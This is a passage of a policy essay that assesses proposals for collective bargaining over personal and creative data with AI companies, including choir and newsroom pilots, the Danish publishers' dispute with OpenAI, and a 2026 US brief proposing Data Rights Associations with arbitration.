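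Inaccessible medical data may well be valuable. Henderson and Prewitt point out that the largest collections of breast scans hold three to five million images, while hospitals and laboratories around the world have billions. But the hospital example depends heavily on state power, since only a public system could enrol everybody. The intermediary's monopoly also ends at the national border. People in the next country have much the same bodies, so their records would reveal similar information, just as Ann's data revealed Ben's, and their hospitals could sell those records for less.

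Prewitt also explains why so few trusted data intermediaries have succeeded. Most pass on individuals' preferences, but a union must sometimes override them. He calls the lack of a legal definition for these bodies an "insurmountable obstacle" to organising from below. They have also focused on data that already exists, instead of giving members the confidence to produce data that nobody else has.

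There have been many attempts at alternative data governance, and Duncan cites a 2021 Mozilla Foundation database that lists 110 schemes. But if Prewitt is right about the legal obstacle, the 2023 plan to build coalitions first and win over governments later had little chance. His point about overriding members also conflicts with RadicalxChange's *Sectoral Data Bargaining*, which would give every individual a right to opt out. That right makes an intermediary less coercive but a complete dataset harder to assemble.

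### Do AI companies need the data?

A coalition gains no leverage by threatening to withhold data that the leading developers can do without. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, argue that developers who refuse to bargain will eventually suffer for it. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero, and AI makes it easier to extract value from anything public. They predict that journalists, scientists and artists who can't earn a return will produce less or keep their work secret, leaving models short of new human material.

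This gives the industry as a whole, but no single company, a reason to pay for data. RadicalxChange concedes in its essay on AI ownership that no developer can afford to pay while its competitors train on the same data for free. Vincent and colleagues think competition law may be the most basic obstacle, because authorities could treat joint bargaining by data sellers as anticompetitive. They ask regulators for an exemption, but add in a footnote that collective action could create a "labor cartel" that harms the market.

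Developers pay for some data. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) reports deals of up to hundreds of millions of dollars as labs exhaust public sources. Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) analysed 73 public data deals and found that most of the value went to aggregators, while documented royalties to creators rounded to zero. Their finding supports Prewitt's belief that pooled data brings bargaining power. It also shows that whoever controls the pool can keep the money, so a coalition's fiduciary duties would matter a great deal.

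Authors have also won money by suing. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay about $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a book, to settle the class action *Bartz v. Anthropic*. But the settlement concerned pirated copies. The judge had already ruled that training on the books was fair use, which US copyright law allows without payment. The authors' leverage came from the piracy, and a developer can avoid a similar claim by buying a copy of each book.

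Developers can also avoid relying on a coalition by using synthetic data, which AI models generate. Synthetic data works best where a computer can check the results, as in mathematics and programming. It can't replace a report of yesterday's council meeting or of a patient's reaction to a new drug, so a coalition has most to offer when its data is new, private and hard to guess.

A coalition that builds its own model instead depends on how far open models lag behind those of the leading labs, the gap that worried Prewitt. In late 2026 the best open models are some months behind the best publicly available ones, and the leading labs also have stronger unreleased models. A specialised model can still outperform general models in its own field despite a gap of that size, but it has to keep doing so as they improve.

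Denmark's news publishers bargain through a joint organisation that represents almost the entire national industry, according to the Reuters Institute. It has interim agreements with Google, Bing and three smaller search engines to license the snippets in search results, but no deal with OpenAI. Its chief executive, Karen Rønde, says that OpenAI and Google (for Gemini) do not dispute having trained on Danish news but will not pay for it. In February 2026 the organisation announced a lawsuit against OpenAI.

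The Danish publishers stuck together, but OpenAI still refused a collective deal. No Danish outlet has its own deal with the company either, unlike many publishers elsewhere in Europe. Most of them probably lost little by holding out, since OpenAI tends to sign with one publisher per country, usually the largest. A national industry can hardly be more united, yet AI companies evidently decided they could manage without its permission.

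### Choirs and newsrooms

RadicalxChange presents two pilots as examples of trusted data intermediaries. In one, the UK art institution Serpentine worked with 15 community choirs, which recorded songs by the artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst to train AI models for a 2024 exhibition. Curators, legal experts and an independent data steward acted as the intermediary, and Prewitt provided research support.

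*My Voice, Your Voice, Our Voice* (Ding, Jäger and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 4% of the singers surveyed were uncomfortable with the artists training a model on their recordings, while more than 25% were uncomfortable with people outside the project doing so. Over 92% wanted credit for their choir, but only 34% wanted it for themselves. In an online poll on licence terms, 90% of voters agreed to share the dataset with users who kept to the licence, but only 37 people voted, from choirs with hundreds of singers between them.

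The lawyers then drew up an agreement between Serpentine and the singers on how others may use the recordings. A separate mandate lets solo singers delegate their data protection rights to Serpentine, much as Prewitt wants legislators to allow everywhere. The dataset holds 483 recordings, according to Serpentine Arts Technologies' *Data Card*.

Serpentine's (2025) licence for the dataset is revocable and covers only non-commercial use; any other use requires written permission. A user whose licence ends must delete the recordings, but the deletion clause does not mention models trained on them. The licence also does not restrict uses that the law allows without permission. Where the law lets developers train freely, Serpentine can limit them mainly by refusing to hand over the files.

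This is a working legal template, which is more than most such projects have produced. But it did not test bargaining power, because the artists who wanted the data had planned to involve the singers from the start.

The news project has to deal with less willing companies. RadicalxChange's *Federated Data Bargaining with OpenMined* (2025) announced a prototype in April 2025, built with OpenMined, a foundation that develops privacy software. A publisher installs a plugin on its website and lets a representative, such as a trade association, manage AI companies' access to its articles. The AI system looks up articles as needed to answer questions. This gives publishers more bargaining power than selling training data does, because a model trained on last year's news can't answer questions about today's without new articles. In MyData's *Saving Journalism with Sectoral Data Bargaining* (2025),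 Prewitt and two colleagues acknowledged that AI companies can get similar data elsewhere, or take it with "manageable legal risk".

RadicalxChange now counts "500 Indonesian newsrooms bargaining collectively with AI companies" among its partnerships, but in mid-2026 the bargaining was still only planned. The figure probably covers the whole membership of the Indonesian Cyber Media Association, which has over 500 members according to Halim (2026), in *AI crawlers eat the news and publishers pay for it*. Bezushko (2026), in *AMSI*, reported that at the end of June 2026 the association was testing the OpenMined system with only 50 publishers. It hoped to start serving AI companies by the third quarter. Halim, who works for the Indonesian publisher Tempo, described the local AI provider Sahabat AI as a target for the first phase, not as a customer. In July, Yuniar (2026), in *Indonesia's AI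 copyright push opens new front in war over digital content*, reported that publishers still saw no clear route to compensation.

The newsrooms would also find it hard to withhold their work. Halim writes that some crawlers, the programs that automatically copy web pages, disguise themselves and get round blocks by switching between thousands of internet addresses. In a survey for the association, almost half of the 262 Indonesian media companies did not know how to keep AI crawlers out. Few can afford a long dispute. In another study, 37 of 44 outlets lost visitors between September 2024 and November 2025, and the median fall was about 45%.

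An Indonesian copyright bill would make digital platforms pay for journalism they profit from. But The Jakarta Post's *Copyright and journalism* (2026) points out that a trade agreement with the United States bars Indonesia from requiring American digital services, including Google and Meta, to support its news organisations through paid licences or shared revenue. Newsrooms may have to rely on voluntary deals with those companies.

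## The 2026 proposal for a legal right to bargain over data

In August 2026, Prewitt and three co-authors proposed a US law that would force companies to bargain over data. The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank concerned with marriage and family life, published their brief, *Toward Associational Data Rights*. Daniel Cochrane, the lead author, is a senior fellow there and used to work at the conservative Heritage Foundation, according to the institute's *5 Questions With Family Studies*. The others are Salomé Viljoen and Lacey Strahm of OpenMined, which built the news prototype with RadicalxChange. According to a note in the brief, not every author endorses every argument, so it is not a reliable guide to Prewitt's own views.

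The proposal doesn't sound like Prewitt's earlier work. In the Noema essay, he compared coalitions to credit unions and proposed that people choose one based on what they wanted done with their data. Cochrane and colleagues start from marriage, child-rearing, churches and schools, and believe that products that depend on collecting data are eroding them. Some of their evidence is weak. They cite a survey of young adults as showing that regular use of a romantic AI companion cuts the chance of being in a stable relationship by 46%, but people in unstable relationships may be more likely to use one.

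The new language also changes the design. A household, church, school or small business could join an association as a unit, and the law would favour associations built from such groups. A church would not have to let its congregation vote on data policy, because the authors suggest that the ease of leaving a church could substitute for a vote. That argument is less convincing for a teenager in a religious school than for an adult choosing between insurers. Bargaining would also extend beyond the use of data to features such as push notifications that keep children on their phones.

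### From membership to arbitration

The brief calls its bargaining bodies Data Rights Associations, or DRAs. People could join several, but would generally have only one set of negotiated terms for each product. Someone might use one association for Google Search and another for Google's app store. Members could leave, subject to notice periods and enrolment windows.

A regulator would vet each association twice. It would first grant a charter, much as regulators do for credit unions. The association would have to be a solvent non-profit that its members control, with enough technical skill to negotiate terms and check that companies keep them. The regulator would then certify that it represents enough people to bargain with a particular company, which the brief calls a counterparty. Cochrane and colleagues suggest several thresholds, any one of which would do:

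- members who together bring the company an estimated $1 million a year in revenue;
- 25,000 members who use the company's service, or whose data it collects or uses;
- 25,000 members who each own copyrighted material;
- proof of serious and lasting harm to member communities that are typical of many others.

The revenue test is easier to meet than the 25,000-member test only if the average member brings in more than $40 a year. Both thresholds are low. On a service with a billion users, 25,000 people are one in 40,000, and losing them all would barely affect the company.

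Under this proposal they wouldn't need to leave. Once an association gave notice, the company would have to meet it at reasonable times, hand over relevant information and keep the disputed terms unchanged during the talks. If the talks failed, each side would submit its final terms and a neutral panel would choose between them. Cochrane and colleagues point to a similar mechanism in the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, a 2023 bill for news publishers.

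Because the panel has to pick one side's offer, a side that makes an extreme demand risks losing. Suppose an association wants $10 per member, the company offers $1, and the panel thinks $4 would be fair. The company wins because its offer is closer to $4. If the association had asked for $6, it would have won.

In Prewitt's earlier plan, members pressured a company by striking, which cut them off from services they needed. The 2026 proposal avoids this problem through arbitration. The company could not degrade the service for members or charge them for belonging to an association, but if the arbitration panel's terms made the product unprofitable, it could still charge everyone or withdraw the product.

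The panel would find privacy harder to judge than prices, because there is no obvious midpoint between a ban on training chatbots with private conversations and a promise to remove names first. Cochrane and colleagues don't give the panel a standard for judging what is fair, although its decisions would strongly affect who gained from the law. Comparing two packages is still easier than writing rules for everybody, a task Prewitt thought no regulator could manage.

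### Thirty associations and one company

A service with 100 million users could face up to 4,000 associations of 25,000 members each. To avoid thousands of separate negotiations, the company could ask for a joint process once two associations had given notice, and the associations could ask for one if enough of them agreed. A regulator would decide how many bargaining groups the company could reasonably deal with, and the associations would sort themselves into that many groups. If too many associations (perhaps two-thirds) failed to do so, the regulator would put all the interested associations into a single group.

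Suppose that unit has 30 associations, ten in each size class:

| Class | Associations | Members in each | Share of all members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 10 | 1,000,000 | 89% |
| Medium | 10 | 100,000 | 9% |
| Small | 10 | 25,000 | 2% |

A simple majority of associations, 16 of the 30, can ratify terms. Those 16 could be the ten small associations and six of the medium ones, which together have less than 8% of the members. Associations that represent 75% of members can also ratify terms, and nine of the large ones are enough to reach that share.

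Each class has some protection from the others, because two-thirds of the associations in any class can veto the terms. The brief is loosely worded here, but the veto seems to apply to both routes. In a class of ten, seven small associations with under 2% of all members could therefore block a deal that everyone else wanted.

After a veto, the associations would approve several packages by plurality, as many as the number of bargaining groups that the regulator originally allowed. If it allowed three, the three most popular packages would go forward. This is a sensible way to keep a minority from holding up everyone else, but if the regulator allowed only one group, a plurality could approve the same package that the small associations had just vetoed. Cochrane and colleagues leave open whether the plurality counts associations or members. If it counts members, the large associations could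 fill all three places.

Joint bargaining would save the company money but reduce variety. The proposal's main objection to regulation is that it imposes one set of rules on communities with different values, and three packages for thousands of associations would be only a modest improvement.

### Terms for people who never joined

Some of the terms an association wins would also apply to non-members. Cochrane and colleagues call a term generally applicable if the company could reasonably extend it to all users in a similar position and it serves a widely shared interest in privacy or control. A ban on selling data to brokers would probably qualify, but a royalty for authors would not, so only members would receive it. The company would have to place non-members on the most protective generally applicable terms by default, though non-members could opt out.

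This rule would address much of the problem in the Ann and Ben example. If Ann's association won a privacy term, that term would also cover Ben's data by default, and the company could not pay him to opt out.

It also gives people a reason not to join. If membership costs $10 a year and the privacy terms apply to everyone, a non-member gets the same privacy without paying the $10. Associations would then be in much the same position as unions under the "right to work" laws that Prewitt criticised.

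The brief answers that associations can reserve payments for members. That should work for authors. If a company pays $100 for each member's work and the association keeps 10%, an author who doesn't join forgoes $90. But it gives people no reason to join an association that seeks only privacy or safer products for children. Cochrane and colleagues expect such associations to run as charities. Since an association needs just 25,000 members, free riding probably wouldn't prevent it from forming, but dues of $10 each would raise only $250,000 a year for negotiations with some of the richest companies in the world. The associations with the most money would tend to be those that sell access to data.

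The association and the company would also decide together which terms count as generally applicable, and both have reasons to keep the list short. The association wants benefits that attract members, and the company wants to limit its costs. A regulator would have to check their classification on behalf of people who had no part in the talks.

Companies could instead require users to join an association, as long as the companies didn't choose which one. The screen might list the associations in random order to keep it impartial. This would end free riding, but many members would have picked a name just to get past the screen. Given the low turnout in Facebook's votes, they seem unlikely to monitor their representatives closely.

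### Whom the association must serve

An association's officers would owe its members duties of care and loyalty, as in Prewitt's coalitions. The brief adds a duty of disclosure, under which officers would have to tell members what they need to know before voting on terms or deciding whether to stay. Members could sue over a breach.

Cochrane and colleagues liken associations to "information fiduciaries", an idea the legal scholar Jack Balkin (2015) developed to protect digital privacy and stop online businesses from overreaching. Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, object that the model would do little about companies with huge market shares and businesses built on surveillance, and might make lawmakers complacent about both. They also argue that a duty to users would undercut directors' duties to shareholders, a claim that *A General Defense of Information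 Fiduciaries* (2021) disputes.

Most of this criticism does not apply to the 2026 proposal, because Balkin would place the duties on companies such as Facebook and Google. As Khan and Pozen describe it, these companies would owe their users the kind of loyalty that doctors owe patients. A Data Rights Association, by contrast, has no shareholders and represents the users. Its funding could still create a conflict of interest, since it might keep a share of members' payments or charge companies a fee for arranging terms. Cochrane and colleagues would let the law set those fees to prevent kickbacks, but even a fee set by law rewards the association for making a deal when its members might be better off without one.

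The warning about complacency is harder to dismiss. Legislators could treat bargaining rights as a substitute for limits on what companies may collect. The authors say basic privacy rules are necessary, but their framework wouldn't guarantee them.

An association's loyalty to its members also leaves out the other people their data describes. The brief addresses this problem better than the earlier proposals did. If Ann's association lets a company use her genetic data, and this unreasonably impairs the rights of members of Ben's association, Ben's association could seek damages or a court order. The threat of such suits is meant to push associations to agree on terms together. If their terms conflict, a mediator or arbitrator would step in.

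Cochrane and colleagues leave arbitrators and courts to decide what counts as an unreasonable impairment. If it includes any inference about a relative or a similar stranger, nearly every large data deal would give somebody grounds to sue. If it covers only records that Ben helped to create, others could still learn about his genes from Ann's. Their broad definition of shared data includes DNA that reveals relatives' traits, which points to the first reading. People who belong to no association would have to rely on the general terms.

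### Cartels and captured regulators

The 2026 brief proposes a limited exemption from competition law to remove the obstacle that Vincent, Prewitt and Li described. It is modeled on the Capper-Volstead Act of 1922, which let farmers bargain with grain buyers through cooperatives. Associations could not use the exemption for monopolistic conduct, and companies could not act together against them except in a supervised joint process.

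The case for an exemption is arguably stronger for personal data than it was for grain, because selling one person's data can reveal information about other people. It is weaker for copyrighted books and songs, where the main effect might just be a higher price. The proposal also goes well beyond an exemption, since it obliges the buyer to negotiate and possibly to accept the seller's terms. That obligation would be a heavier burden for a mid-sized AI developer than for Google, and the suggested carve-outs for small businesses wouldn't help a developer of that size.

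The proposal includes safeguards against the capture of associations. Companies could not create or control an association, or offer its representatives benefits to influence its decisions. Associations would face regular audits, and the regulator could revoke their charters. Fake members are another risk because 25,000 accounts could start a compulsory negotiation. The brief therefore suggests proof of personhood that keeps members' identities private.

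The proposal offers much less protection against capture of the regulator, which would charter associations, certify their membership numbers and decide how many groups a company must bargain with. Associations would also have to serve the public interest, judged by factors like those the Federal Communications Commission uses for broadcast licences. An administration could use this vague test to refuse a charter to a group it disliked. Accredited outside auditors could take over some routine oversight, and courts could presumably review decisions. Even so, the proposal gives one agency a great deal of discretion, although it starts from distrust of top-down regulation.

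### Proving what a model learned from

Even a good agreement is of little use if nobody can tell whether the company has kept it. Cochrane and colleagues imagine an association for family life that wins a ban on using members' conversations to train AI companions that simulate intimacy. The company would train its models on machines that produce cryptographic proof of which software and data sources they used. The association would run periodic audits to confirm that members' conversations were not in the training data, without reading the conversations or seeing the company's secrets.

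The proposal's best example of such proof at scale is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, whose servers must prove what software they are running before an iPhone will send them data. That system protects a user's request while a server handles it, but it doesn't show what went into a model months earlier, which is much harder to prove. A proof about one training run also can't rule out another run on different machines. And a company could have one model rewrite members' conversations as synthetic dialogues, then train a second model on those, so that an auditor searching for the original conversations would find nothing.

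An agreement could ban such rewritten data, but the auditor would need records of where every dataset came from. The association's right to demand information would help, as would a whistleblower. Congress has also considered disclosure. According to PYMNTS, Senator John Curtis promoted the CLEAR Act, his bill with Senator Adam Schiff, as a way of "shedding light on how generative AI models are trained".

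### Prospects in Congress

The brief has drawn little published criticism. Mitchell (2026) covered it favorably in *New Study Proposes Creation of Data Rights Associations to Counteract AI Abuses*, an article in the Daily Signal, a conservative outlet. Cochrane told Mitchell that conventional regulation is needed but often arrives after harmful business models are entrenched.

No bill in Congress appears to create Data Rights Associations. The closest is the *Protect Working Musicians Act of 2026*, which Representative Ross and three colleagues introduced in June. It would let small owners of music copyrights negotiate together with large streaming platforms and generative AI companies, or jointly refuse to license their music. This would remove the antitrust obstacle for one group, but the companies would have no duty to bargain and there would be no arbitration, so OpenAI could treat American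 musicians as it treated Danish publishers.

Other proposals rely on the individual rights that the brief considers inadequate. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would let creators sue companies that train AI on their work without permission, according to Law360's *Sens. Float Bill To Protect Against AI Data Piracy*. Lawsuits can bring in money, as the Anthropic settlement did, but they don't give a community a continuing say over how companies use the community's data.

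The SECURE Data Act, the main House Republican privacy bill, could obstruct the proposal. Kerry (2026), in *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round*, writes that the bill would broadly override state privacy laws and that it deepens the divisions between the parties. Cochrane and colleagues want states to be able to create associations if Congress does not, and a broad override might prevent that. Their proposal also depends on members' right to sue, but House Republicans planned to limit private lawsuits, according to Bloomberg Government's *House GOP to Propose Revamped National Data Privacy Standard* (2026). LegiScan's *SECURE Data Act* (2026) shows that the bill was still in committee in late August. It will lapse with the current Congress if it doesn't pass by early January 2027.

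The brief may win support across party lines because its authors have different politics. One is a former Heritage researcher and another is a law professor who wants data law to reduce inequality, and two such people rarely back the same bill. The brief's appeals to family and church may also reach Republicans who would ignore a proposal for data unions.

Supporters of organised labour may prefer a different route. McCullough, Newman and Nguyen (2026), in *Robotics Is Coming for Workers’ Data. It’s Time for a National Response*, call for worker power and stronger labour laws as companies collect workplace data to train robots. A photograph with their article shows factory workers in India with cameras strapped to their heads to record their movements. Where a single employer collects the data, a union has an advantage over a Data Rights Association because its members can stop the recording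 by stopping work. Few factories have the 25,000 workers needed to meet the brief's main threshold, so most workforces would have to join a wider association. The brief would let some union members also join a separate association, but it doesn't settle which body would bargain over the cameras.
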